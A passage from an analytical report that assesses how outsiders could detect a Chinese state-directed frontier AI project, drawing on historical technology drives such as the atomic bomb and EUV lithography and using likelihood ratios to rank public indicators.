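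Beijing could reassign this capacity more easily than any other. The Party chooses the heads of these companies, so instructing them to serve one user would need no new law. The regulator has told the companies to build but has not named a user, and so far they sell to anyone who pays. China Mobile's general manager described the company's next priorities as connecting different kinds of chip, scheduling across regions and offering model services, which are the plans of a cloud business.

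Rules on domestic chips are stricter, but they cover only what data centres buy. The Five-Year Plan calls for hardware and software that China controls. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. Such a rule guarantees sales for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers, but it does not allocate computing time among AI developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and no official rule that does so has become public.

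Buying domestic chips does not by itself make the country's chips easier to combine, because each design has its own software. More than ten Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to run one recent SenseTime model. If the state-assets regulator told all its companies to standardise on one design, their chips would become much more useful for a single training run. The regulator might only want to save on maintenance, so the order would be stronger evidence of AI mobilization if it also required the companies to put the chips at one site.

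### From renting to requisition

Registration is still voluntary in Shanghai, the city whose terms are easiest to check. In 2026 its data bureau and communications regulator invited suppliers to join the city's computing platforms. Suppliers that join must connect their systems, report the type and amount of capacity they have, and normally stay for at least a year. A compulsory register that covered private training clusters would be new, but it would not by itself show mobilization, because officials could also use it to plan electricity supply or enforce the rules on domestic chips. The information suppliers had to report would help to indicate its purpose. An energy planner needs to know how much power a site draws, while somebody assembling a training cluster needs to know how the chips are connected and when their current jobs end.

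Public computing centres often give priority to a class of work, such as weather forecasts or state research projects. A rule that put one named laboratory's training runs first in every queue would be harder to explain as ordinary administration, because it would favour a single developer over its rivals. The rule would probably first appear in a platform's terms of service or a state telecom company's contracts, and displaced customers would have a reason to talk about it. But it would do little to help train a frontier model unless it covered large clusters, because priority at fifty scattered sites does not provide a single large machine.

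Quotas could also have an innocent purpose. The industry ministry already promotes cheap computing for small companies, so it might order cloud providers to reserve a tenth of their capacity for these companies. If the order reserved that capacity for a national laboratory instead, it would meet one of the four tests of a state-directed project, allocation by command.

China's 2010 law on national defence mobilisation lets governments requisition civilian resources, with compensation, once the state has declared a mobilisation. To take chips in peacetime, Beijing would need another legal basis or informal pressure. Investors in Alibaba or Tencent would probably notice if the company lost a large training cluster.

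Approval of one very large cluster would point to a project only if the documents also showed whom it was for. The cluster would have to be larger than any that companies already have, which means well over 100,000 cards of one design at one site. Even a cluster that large would be infrastructure if the operator had to sell time to all customers at a published price. If the approval named a laboratory or a single developer as operator and reserved the machine for its model, the state would have assigned compute by order. Outsiders would probably have months of warning, since the operator would still have to build the cluster and get it working, whereas a quota order on existing clusters could take effect within weeks.

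## What documents showed in earlier Chinese state technology drives

Earlier Chinese technology drives are a test of whether a state-directed AI project would leave public evidence. In some drives the state hid a project it fully commanded, while in others it published many plans without running any such project.

### The bomb and the satellite

Mao Zedong told the Politburo in 1955 that China would seek an atomic bomb, according to The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* Internal guidelines from July 1958 called for concentrating people, materials and money on nuclear weapons, and said other construction projects would have to "take second place".

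An order for a single AI project might look like the Central Committee's order of 16 July 1961, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1961) publishes in translation. Party leaders wanted officials to narrow the range of their work so that China could make a breakthrough in atomic energy. They sent the order to the planning and economic commissions, the military, the trade unions and the Party's Organization Department, which assigns officials to posts. All supplies for the nuclear ministry were to travel as military freight, to keep them secret and on time.

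In November 1962 the Party set up the Central Special Committee to oversee the atomic bomb program. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and the other fourteen members were vice premiers and officials of ministerial rank, so it could overrule any ministry that held something back. It later took on missiles and satellites, and China launched its first satellite in 1970. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated long afterwards that the bomb had cost 10.7 billion yuan between 1955 and 1964, about two years of the defence budget at the time.

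China's nuclear weapons programme would have passed all four tests of a state-directed project, but outsiders could read almost nothing about how it worked. They could read that China wanted a bomb, because in August 1963 the government publicly complained that the Soviet Union had refused to supply a sample weapon. The government did not disclose who was building the Chinese weapon, or where.

*Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al., on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964) contains Zhou's report of 11 October that the first device could explode between 15 and 20 October, depending on the weather. The archive's source for the letter is a Party history journal from 1994, thirty years later. Much of the record is still closed. According to the Wilson Center, the main published collection of Central Committee documents includes only about a dozen records on the bomb and satellite programme.

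Soon after the test, Zhou passed on the top leaders' decision to drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, test a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and test a hydrogen bomb in 1967, according to a book extract in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. China met all three dates. The leaders had set deadlines for specific capabilities, but they shared them only with the people who needed them.

Foreign governments got their warning of China's nuclear test from satellite images, which US intelligence had used by August 1964 to identify the test site at Lop Nor. US analysts expected no test before the end of the year because they had misjudged China's supply of uranium. The uranium came from a plant in Lanzhou. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, analysts were confused after the test because they did not believe the plant had been running long enough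 to produce it.

The absence of leading physicists from scientific journals was another sign. Wang Ganchang took the name Wang Jing in 1961 and disappeared from public scientific life for 17 years. Other leading physicists disappeared in the same way. An outsider tracking Chinese authors might have noticed that the country's best nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, but would not have learned from this what they were doing.

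### Sixteen projects, thirteen names

The 2006 long-term science plan was far more open. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) reports that more than 2,000 scientists, engineers and executives took part in the preparations, which began in 2003. Foreign scholars also contributed. The drafting then continued in private, and ministries argued over priorities until Premier Wen Jiabao intervened.

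The centrepiece of China's 2006–2020 science and technology plan was a set of national major projects, modelled partly on the bomb and satellite programme. In the Ministry of Science and Technology's text, the State Council's *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要（2006━2020年）* refers to 16 projects but names only 13, including chip manufacturing, large aircraft and Moon exploration. It also has no text under its headings for national defence, laser technology and aerospace technology.

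Outsiders therefore knew from the start that some projects had not been named. The US National Research Council's *China's Medium- and Long-Term Plan* (2012) describes the unnamed projects as presumably military. RSIS's *China’s [Secret] Civil-Military Megaprojects* (2013), from a research school in Singapore, lists three candidates suggested by the scholar Tai Ming Cheung: laser fusion, the second-generation BeiDou navigation satellites and hypersonic vehicles. Chinese officials have since publicly described BeiDou as one of the major projects, but the case for the other two still rests mostly on inference.

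The gap between the 16 projects announced and the 13 listed was easy to find and was good evidence that hidden projects existed. Analysts could apply the same check to any future plan that gives a total number of AI projects but lists fewer. The check would not identify the missing projects, and drafters could prevent it from working by leaving hidden projects out of the total.

Unlike the bomb programme, the named projects had no single body commanding them, and each had its own management office. RSIS gives an estimate of 500 billion yuan (about $75 billion) in special funding for the whole plan. A typical call for proposals is *国家科技重大专项“极大规模集成电路制造装备及成套工艺”2011年项目指南*, the 2011 guide for the chip-equipment project. It lists dozens of tasks with technical goals and dates, and opens them to bidding. For many tasks, the central government, the local government and the company were each to pay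 a third.

The application form has a box for the secrecy level, from "public" to "top secret". An open programme could therefore include classified tasks, and an outsider could not have told from the full guide which winning bids were classified.

China kept using this model. The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) built on the 2006 plan and was also public. In 2018 the science ministry opened a major project on new-generation AI with the same kind of public call and divided the work among many teams. A headline about a "national major AI project" may therefore refer to a grant programme that has existed for years.

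### Chips in public, lithography in secret

The state announced its semiconductor drive openly. In June 2014 the State Council published guidelines for the chip industry, which named lithography machines among the equipment to develop. A leading group under Vice Premier Ma Kai coordinated the work, and in September the government set up the national chip fund. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase and 204 billion in its second, in 2019. Within months, an observer could have correctly concluded from the guidelines, the leading group and the fund together that the mobilization was serious.

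Readers of policy documents would have learned much less about the most centralised part of the drive, the effort to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed in December that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

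The project nearly passed the four tests. It had a dated goal, and it fell under a chip strategy led by Ding Xuexiang, the director of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes that employed thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers worked under false names, as Wang Ganchang had. Some Huawei employees slept at their workplaces during the week, and teams did not know what the others were doing. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for nearly all of this and found no public directive establishing the project.

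Public signs of Chinese EUV research, however, went back fifteen years. The chip-equipment guide, whose deadline was May 2010, had invited bids to develop a photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the silicon, for EUV. In June 2017 the Changchun Institute of Optics announced that its project on key EUV technologies had passed its official review. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *化学所承担的国家科技重大专项(02专项)极紫外光刻胶项目顺利通过国家验收* (2018) reports that an EUV photoresist project passed its review in May 2018, having produced 15 patent applications and nine doctoral graduates.

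These announcements were accurate, but they described ordinary research grants for small teams. Reuters dates the government's push to about 2019, so a reader who declared in 2010 or 2017 that China had a Manhattan Project would have been too early.

Later recruitment and patent records were better indicators. From 2019, Chinese governments offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan, according to policy documents reviewed by Reuters. Lin Nan, who had led light-source technology at ASML, moved to the Shanghai Institute of Optics, where his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. In March 2025, the Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Reuters' sources credit that institute with getting the prototype's optical system to work.

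Lin's team also published its results, and zhangxinyue (2025) reported in April that the team's light source converted 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, below the 5.5 percent required for commercial use. According to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025), rumours about Chinese EUV had circulated for months by late 2025.

By mid-2025, a careful reader could have concluded that China was spending heavily on EUV and had hired people who knew how to build it. But nothing in these records pointed to the Shenzhen laboratory, Huawei's coordinating role or the 2028 goal. Even after the Reuters report, outsiders disagreed about how much China had built. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) describes the achievement as a light source, a difficult first step, while Reuters describes a prototype of the whole machine.

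A second case shows how long a useful record can go unnoticed. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified a state-owned Shanghai company called Aishengna as the maker of a less advanced type of lithography machine. The company had registered in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital and two shareholders, both state-owned. It had absorbed teams from two existing developers, shared an address with one of them, and had no website.

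The registration had been available for almost three years, but it meant little to anyone who did not already suspect the company. An AI project might similarly appear in registration records as a new company with a lot of state capital, no products and the same address as a model developer.

Huawei also gains some of its influence over the chip supply chain by spending money. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei funds lithography suppliers and pushes their machines into the factories of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Each investment would look like ordinary business to an outsider.

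Some lithography developers seek publicity. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes South Korean experts who attribute such announcements to political signalling and a search for funding. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled that China had attracted attention some years earlier with an older type of lithography machine, but said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

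### Loud campaigns without a project

Premier Li Keqiang launched Internet Plus in March 2015, and the State Council issued opinions on it in July. They covered eleven fields, including farming, finance, transport and AI. In May 2016, four central agencies issued a three-year plan for AI under the same slogan, and provinces wrote their own versions.

Official documents made Internet Plus look like a huge mobilization. It had a cabinet directive, ministry plans and a slogan that officials repeated widely, but it produced no central internet project. Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent competed fiercely and built most of the payment and shopping services that people associate with the period. AI Plus copies the name and much of the structure of Internet Plus, so the earlier campaign is probably the best single guide to what AI Plus will produce.

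China ran a smaller campaign for the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds. In September 2023 the industry ministry and four other bodies, including the one that supervises central state-owned companies, published a three-year plan for it. The plan's targets for 2025 were three to five companies with global influence and three to five industrial clusters.

The goal for companies closely resembles the call for "ecosystem-dominating enterprises" in the 2026 opinions on AI in manufacturing. No national metaverse project followed, and no company had to give up staff or servers to another. Ministries seem to write such goals for any industry they want to promote, which is a reason to give the AI version little weight.

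### Made in China 2025 goes quiet

In May 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing in ten fields. That October the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015) published a detailed roadmap that began with chips and the equipment to make them. Officials soon used the plan to justify spending. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *“增材制造与激光制造”重点专项2017年度项目申报指南*, a call for research on 3D printing and laser manufacturing, cites the plan as a basis for about 640 million yuan in grants.

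Made in China 2025 alarmed the US government, which cited it during the trade dispute of 2018. Chinese officials then stopped talking about the plan, and in March 2019 the premier left it out of his annual work report for the first time since the plan's launch. Someone who tracked only mentions of the plan's name might have concluded that Beijing had dropped the policy.

But the state kept funding the effort. Seven months after the slogan disappeared from the work report, it launched a second phase of the chip fund, about 50 percent larger than the first. Much of the roadmap's content also remains in the 15th Five-Year Plan's list of areas for extraordinary measures.

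The term "general AI" faded from central documents after 2023. Leaders may have lost interest in the term, or they may have wanted to avoid giving Washington another reason to restrict chip exports. Analysts can test these explanations by looking for the same work under other names in grants, equipment purchases and the budgets of particular institutes. Spending of that kind was still easy to find after officials stopped publicizing Made in China 2025.

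### The cases side by side

The table shows what outsiders could see at the time through each channel.

| Case | One commanded project? | Text | Institution | Laboratory | Budget | Allocation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1955–64 | Yes | Aim public, orders secret | Secret | Physicists vanished; photographs showed sites | Hidden | Ordered in secret | Up to 30 years or more for documents |
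| Named projects of 2006 | No, many teams | Full list | Public | Many results announced | Partly public | Open bidding | None |
| Withheld projects of 2006 | Probably several | Only their number | Hidden | Some papers and facilities | Hidden | Unknown | Years, still incomplete |
| Chip industry drive, from 2014 | Only in parts | Public | Public | Mostly companies | Fund size public | Mostly by investment | Months |
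| EUV lithography, from about 2019 | Yes | No directive | Commission known, its role hidden | Job offers, patents, papers | Hidden | Staff assigned in secret | About six years |
| Internet Plus, from 2015 | No | Very loud | Existing ministries | None | Scattered | None | None |
| Metaverse, from 2023 | No | Loud | Existing ministries | None | Scattered | None | None |
| Made in China 2025, after 2018 | No, many programmes | Silent | Little change | Work continued | Chip fund grew | Little change | Months |

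Policy documents were the most often misleading indicator. Many were published about Internet Plus and the metaverse with no state project behind them, while the project to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography went ahead without a published directive. Documents were a useful indicator for the chip industry, where the state needed thousands of companies and investors to respond.

The recruitment and movement of specialists gave the best warning of the hidden projects. The state could classify the bomb and the EUV machine, but it still had to find specialists, who had publication records and former employers. This evidence is very noisy, because institutes advertise jobs and scientists change employers all the time. It was most useful when few people had the relevant expertise, as with the former head of a technology that only one company in the world had mastered.

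Allocation is the part of the definition that best separates a real project from promotion, but outsiders did not see it in time in either of the two clearest cases. Under the 1961 order, supplies moved as military freight so that nobody would notice. The budget was more useful for checking whether a known policy continued than for discovering an unknown project.

All of this rests on very few cases. Only two reasonably well-known efforts, the bomb and EUV, were clearly single commanded projects, and they are sixty years apart. The sample also leaves out any project the state hid successfully, especially one that failed and left nothing to reveal, which probably makes Chinese secrecy look weaker than it is.

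### How AI differs

In the 1950s and 1960s, the state employed nearly all of China's physicists and could send them to work in the desert. Today, most of the people who know how to train frontier models work for private companies, where they own shares, publish under their own names and are sought by rival firms. If thirty of them joined a state project under false names, their former colleagues would know within weeks, and some would tell others.

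Unlike atomic bombs, AI models are also commercial products, so customers would soon notice if an AI developer gave up its engineers and chips. But the commercial business also makes a mobilization harder to detect, because a training run needs the same chips, buildings and electricity as ordinary AI services, whereas the bomb needed a test site that satellites could photograph.

Huawei's role in lithography is a reason not to rely too much on private ownership. Although Huawei is a private company with a large commercial business, it isolated its teams and kept the project out of the press for years. It helped that Huawei, like DeepSeek, is not listed on a stock exchange.

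An AI mobilization may differ from these earlier drives most in its speed. The bomb took nine years from decision to test, and the EUV effort had run for about six before Reuters described it. A frontier training run takes months. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, and Aishengna's registration attracted no attention for almost three years. An AI project that started with existing chips and experienced teams could finish its first model before either kind of record became useful, so early warning would have to come from missing people, displaced customers or delayed products.

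## How much each indicator should change an estimate

An indicator is useful only if it is more likely to appear when a state-directed frontier project exists than when none does. The likelihood ratio, which measures this difference, is the probability of an observation if there is a project divided by its probability if there isn't. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate, however dramatic it looks.

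### A worked example

The numbers in this example only illustrate the method. Suppose 1,000 possible Chinas fit what an outsider knows at the start, and 50 of them have a state-directed frontier project. The starting estimate, or prior, is then 5 percent.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hypothetical cases are ones in which China has a project, for a starting estimate of 5 percent. If a set phrase about general AI would appear in 80 percent of the cases with a project and 40 percent of those without, it would appear in 40 and 380 cases respectively. Seeing the phrase therefore raises the estimate from 5 percent to 40/420, or about 9.5 percent.

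An order to hand chips to one developer would be much rarer. Take 1,000 hypothetical cases, with China running a project in 50 of them, or 5 percent. Suppose outsiders would see such an order in 50 percent of the cases with a project, and in 2 percent of the cases without one, where officials wanted the chips for something else. They would then see the order in 25 cases with a project and 19 without, so seeing it would raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 57 percent.

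| Observation | Probability with a project | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | 5 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase appears | 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
| The order appears | 50% | 2% | 25 | 57% |
| No order appears | 50% | 98% | 0.51 | 2.6% |

Finding the order would raise the estimate by more than 50 points, but failing to find it would lower the estimate by less than three, because the order stays hidden in half of the projects in the example.

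The result also depends on the prior, so two analysts can agree on how strong an indicator is and still reach very different estimates. Someone who started at 20 percent would reach 33 percent after seeing the phrase and 86 percent after seeing the order.

People tend to neglect the probability that an indicator would appear without a project. Internet Plus had a cabinet directive, ministry plans and a national slogan, which feel like signs of mobilization, but it had no project behind it.

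### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios for the phrase and the order gives 50, which would raise an estimate of 5 percent to about 72 percent. This is correct only if the two are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make the other more likely once we know whether a project exists. If the phrase appeared only because the order contained it, the phrase adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 57 percent.

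Treating related indicators as independent causes an error that grows with the number of indicators. Suppose two laboratories merge, researchers move to a new site and chips arrive there, and that each event has a 50 percent chance of occurring if China has a project and a 10 percent chance if it does not. Multiplying the three ratios of 5 gives 125, which would raise an estimate of 5 percent to 87 percent. But a ministry that merged the laboratories to save money would also move their staff and equipment. If one decision always produces all three events, the ratio of 5 should be counted only once, and the estimate should rise to about 21 percent.

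To avoid this mistake, an analyst can assume that the first indicator had an innocent cause and ask how surprising the next one would then be.

News reports can share a source in the same way. In June, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) first reported the national data-centre plan, worth about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion), citing unnamed people familiar with it. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* repeated the story and credited Bloomberg. Ten articles based on the Bloomberg report would still count as one piece of evidence.

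The sum wasn't new either. In January 2025, when three agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure, officials forecast about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). That was a forecast of total investment rather than a spending plan, so the matching figures could conceal a real change. But even without an AI mobilization, Beijing would have reason to plan data centres centrally, because it wants to stop wasteful local building. The story's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

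### The indicators ranked

The ranking below is a judgement. A weak indicator has a likelihood ratio below 3 and would raise an estimate of 5 percent to at most about 14 percent. A moderate one has a ratio between 3 and 10 and could raise the same estimate to about 34 percent. A strong one has a ratio above 10. The delays assume that the government fails to keep the event secret.

| Indicator | Strength | Likeliest innocent explanation | Delay before outsiders see it |
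|---|---|---|---|
| Order to give chips or machine time to one developer | Strong | Another urgent state task | Weeks to months |
| One named body may take staff and chips from others | Strong | A wider reform of research bodies | Days |
| Research heads of several rivals join one state body | Strong | Short advisory posts | Weeks if listed, months if not |
| State investor controls several developers and cancels one's model | Strong | Rescue of a failing company | Weeks to months |
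| Very large cluster approved for one developer's model | Strong | Support for a local champion | Months |
| Dated goal for what a model can do | Strong | A prize for competing teams | Days |
| Full-time AI project office | Moderate | Running AI Plus or controlling risks | Months |
| Budget line for one AI programme | Moderate | Grants to many teams | Up to a year |
| Model funding goes from dozens of winners to one | Moderate | Simpler grant management | Months |
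| "Study" becomes "build" for very large clusters | Moderate | Capacity for rent | Days |
| AI laboratories in different cities merge | Moderate | Saving money | Weeks |
| State laboratory trains a large model from scratch | Moderate | Companies stop sharing their models | Months |
| A laboratory's authors stay but stop publishing | Moderate | Military use of existing models | Six months to a year |
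| Compulsory register of private training clusters | Weak | Planning electricity supply | Weeks |
| Models added to the list for extraordinary measures | Weak | More money for several developers | Days |
| Leading group or commission for AI | Weak | Coordinating ministries | Days to months |
| Unexplained growth in the science budget | Weak | Delayed projects, or chips | A year or more |
| Minority state stake in a developer | Weak | Investment or supply-chain policy | Weeks |
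| Flagship model delayed or no longer open | Weak | Chip shortage or export rule | Weeks |
| More mentions of AI, general AI or the whole-of-nation system | Weak | Officials repeating slogans | Days |

Officials lose little by publishing a phrase or founding a committee, so they do both often. Nearly all the strong indicators involve someone losing engineers, chips or control of a company, and the news would often come from whoever lost them.

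### Combinations that are hard to explain otherwise

Indicators are most convincing together when they have different innocent explanations. Suppose two leading developers delayed their next models and turned away cloud customers. A chip shortage would explain both, and the US rule of November 2026 makes such a shortage likely. If the people who ran those companies' largest training runs then joined the same state laboratory, the shortage would not explain their move, because a company with few chips needs its best engineers even more.

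A state laboratory might start training a model from scratch around the time a state telecom company stops renting out its largest cluster. These events could have separate causes. The laboratory might be responding to Alibaba no longer releasing its model weights, and the telecom company might want the chips for its own model. But if the laboratory's model needed about as many chips as the telecom company had withdrawn from rental, it would be hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

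Evidence about who controls AI companies can be combined with evidence about what happens inside them. If a state investor took over two developers, cancelled one's model and gave the computing time to the other, the accounts of the developer that lost its model would help explain the decision. An investor might do this to rescue a company that was running out of money, but would have little commercial reason to do it to one that was growing fast, so the second case would be stronger evidence of mobilization.

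Other combinations of indicators are weaker evidence than they appear because they have a single routine cause. New slogans, new officials, a new AI commission and a larger budget could all arrive in spring 2028, after the next Party congress. If several developers stopped releasing open models at once, the export limits that regulators were reportedly discussing in July 2026 would be a more likely reason than mobilization.

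### Whether China already has an AGI programme

Analysts already disagree about what the current evidence shows. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is a top-priority project in a state-directed strategy. His main premise is that frontier research and adoption support each other. In his view, adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research would give China a form of general intelligence that the Party controls. He also thinks the state can direct this work without building models itself, by supplying computing centres, research money and standards and expecting companies to do the rest.

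Johnson's best evidence is a pattern across several levels of government. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI. In 2024 a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute opened a centre for AGI software. In April 2025 Shanghai called for work on five branches of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In June the industry ministry told its units to coordinate the layout of general and industry-specific models.

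This is good evidence that many Chinese officials take AGI seriously, but it is little evidence about whether there is a single project. A central project would eventually narrow the work to a few teams, whereas Shanghai's notice spread it over five fields. Laboratories may also influence officials. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, finds that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify AGI research they already wanted to do.

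Johnson's interpretation of AI Plus is less convincing. He describes its milestones as linked to AGI, but officials could meet its adoption targets with products well short of AGI.

In October 2025 he also forecast more prescriptive targets for computing power, agents and model capability. The industry ministry has since set targets for computing power and industrial agents, but the main central documents still set none for model capability.

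The opposing view starts from China's economic needs. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* points out that people over 60 make up about 22 percent of the population and are expected to make up 32.5 percent by 2035. With fewer workers, China needs more output from each of them, and AI can help only if farms, factories and hospitals use it. On this view, China's leaders are mainly trying to offset demographic decline, so it is unsurprising that AI Plus does not mention AGI.

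Kyle Chan (2026) writes that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, adoption and robots partly because they lack chips and capital. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke reported in 2025 that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate to reach it. The two saw no sign of major investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, still described adoption and state control as Beijing's obsessions.

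Johnson is right that promoting adoption does not show indifference to AGI, since a government could easily promote adoption and pursue AGI at the same time. Trivium accepts that state-backed institutes work on frontier models and thinks military research on frontier AI is highly likely, but correctly replies that the headline national policies still put adoption first. However, a secret project would be least likely to appear in those policies.

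Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence than the policy documents either side cites. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Chan's essay for Brookings. A government in a hurry to build a frontier model would have wanted those chips. Johnson could answer that a government with a longer timeline would put self-reliance first, so the import limits are mainly evidence against a rushed project.

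The size of training runs supports the same conclusion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as China's largest training run of 2025, with about one thirty-third of the computation used for Grok 4, from the American company xAI. If the state had pooled the country's chips by then, it had not used them to train any publicly known model.

#### How the argument has aged

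In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented this dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic won. The believer's most striking evidence was a Bank of China promise of 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, announced in front of major ministries and leading AI companies. The sceptic replied that the money would also go to robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks avoid risky research. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small projects.

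They also disagreed about chips. The believer thought Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get enough of them. The sceptic said that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but that nobody believed in AGI strongly enough to gather them in one place.

Some of the sceptic's points are now out of date. Sugon has exhibited a 100,000-card machine, and investors who once hesitated have put about 160 billion yuan into DeepSeek. But the sceptic's argument about the government still holds. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their tone. Investors have concentrated money in DeepSeek, but there is no known order to transfer its rivals' staff or chips.

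Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts have become less certain that China is not pursuing AGI, partly because of leaked remarks that DeepSeek's founder made to investors in May. Martin Chorzempa told him that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI is by far the technology Beijing cares about most, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve many industries.

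Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She agrees that the 2026 Five-Year Plan treats general AI as something beyond today's large models, but finds that many Chinese scientists expect it to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. A Chinese AGI programme might therefore buy robots before building a giant computing cluster.

An organisation's wording is a poor guide to its capability. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai built a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American laboratories would call these results progress towards self-improving AI, but neither organisation used that term.

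The Commission calls it an open question whether Beijing emphasises adoption by choice or because it lacks chips. The answer affects the prior, because a project becomes more likely as Huawei and others produce more chips if scarcity is the cause, but a larger supply may simply lead to more AI in factories if Beijing prefers adoption.

#### The count of registered models

Companies must file generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian examined more than 6,000 filing records up to November 2025 and found a "free-for-all" in which private companies did most of the development and deployment. China Telecom had filed five models and China Mobile three.

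Other counts of the same system differ widely. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 3,739 tools in April 2025, and Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* attributes them to about 2,353 companies. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the regulator's own total at the end of 2025 was only 748 generative AI services and 435 applications built on them. Qian's figure is higher mainly because it includes a separate register of algorithms that generate text, images, audio and video, where one company can have many entries.

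Local subsidies also inflate the number of filings. Dozens of cities pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each one, so some may be made mainly to collect the money.

The registry is good evidence that China has a large and competitive AI market, but that market would exist even if there were also a state-directed project. The registry omits military research, companies' internal models, and most new versions of registered models. DeepSeek has one entry for its whole model family, and that entry would stay the same if its engineers moved to a state laboratory.

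Recent model releases are more informative. *Red Lines* (2026) describes at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems in June 2026. These companies could hardly have kept releasing strong models if the state had already taken their best engineers and chips.

### What a classified project could hide

The state can most easily hide its own documents. It could classify the founding directive, the project office, the laboratory's mandate and the approval for a cluster, and include the cost in a larger budget item. Nearly all the indicators that normally appear within days come from such documents.

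Buildings and electricity use are harder to hide, but not impossible. If each card needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 cards would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized aluminium smelter. Planners could put the cluster in a disused smelter that still has its grid connection, although satellite images might still show the new cooling equipment.

A project would have the most trouble hiding what it took from other people, because former colleagues, investors and customers would notice. Officials could blame missing chips and late models on US export controls, but those controls would not explain missing staff.

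These effects would be weaker if the project took few chips or people from others. It might use new chips that had never reached the market and recruit graduates instead of famous engineers, though its team would then start out inexperienced. Better training methods could also reduce the number of chips and people it needed.

### What silence proves

If seeing an indicator would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate. People who expect secrecy often forget this. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a new military command complex may conceal an AI data centre. He admits finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert programme would hide such evidence. That is a reason to lower the estimate only slightly after finding nothing, but it cannot justify raising it.

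The worked example shows that silence in official documents can be weak evidence that no project exists. In 10,000 hypothetical cases, China has an open project in 250 and a classified one in another 250. Suppose outsiders would see the allocation order in 90 percent of the open cases and 10 percent of the classified ones, the same 50 percent average as before. The cases in which no order appears would then include 25 open projects, 225 classified projects, and 9,310 cases with neither a project nor an order.

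The total estimate falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, nearly all of it because an open project is now less likely. The probability of a classified project drops only from 2.5 percent to about 2.4 percent, and reading more public directives would reduce it very little.

An absence of news about engineers leaving companies for the state would be more informative. Suppose that, if China has a project, there is a 70 percent chance of news within a year that several companies have lost senior engineers to the state, and a 5 percent chance if it does not. A year without such news would lower the estimate from 2.6 percent to about 0.8 percent. This applies only to a project that is at least a year old, since a newer one would have had less time to attract attention.

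This reasoning also assumes that outsiders are looking for missing engineers. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging the US government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI. If outsiders would notice missing engineers in only 30 percent of cases, a year without reports of any would lower the estimate to about 1.9 percent.
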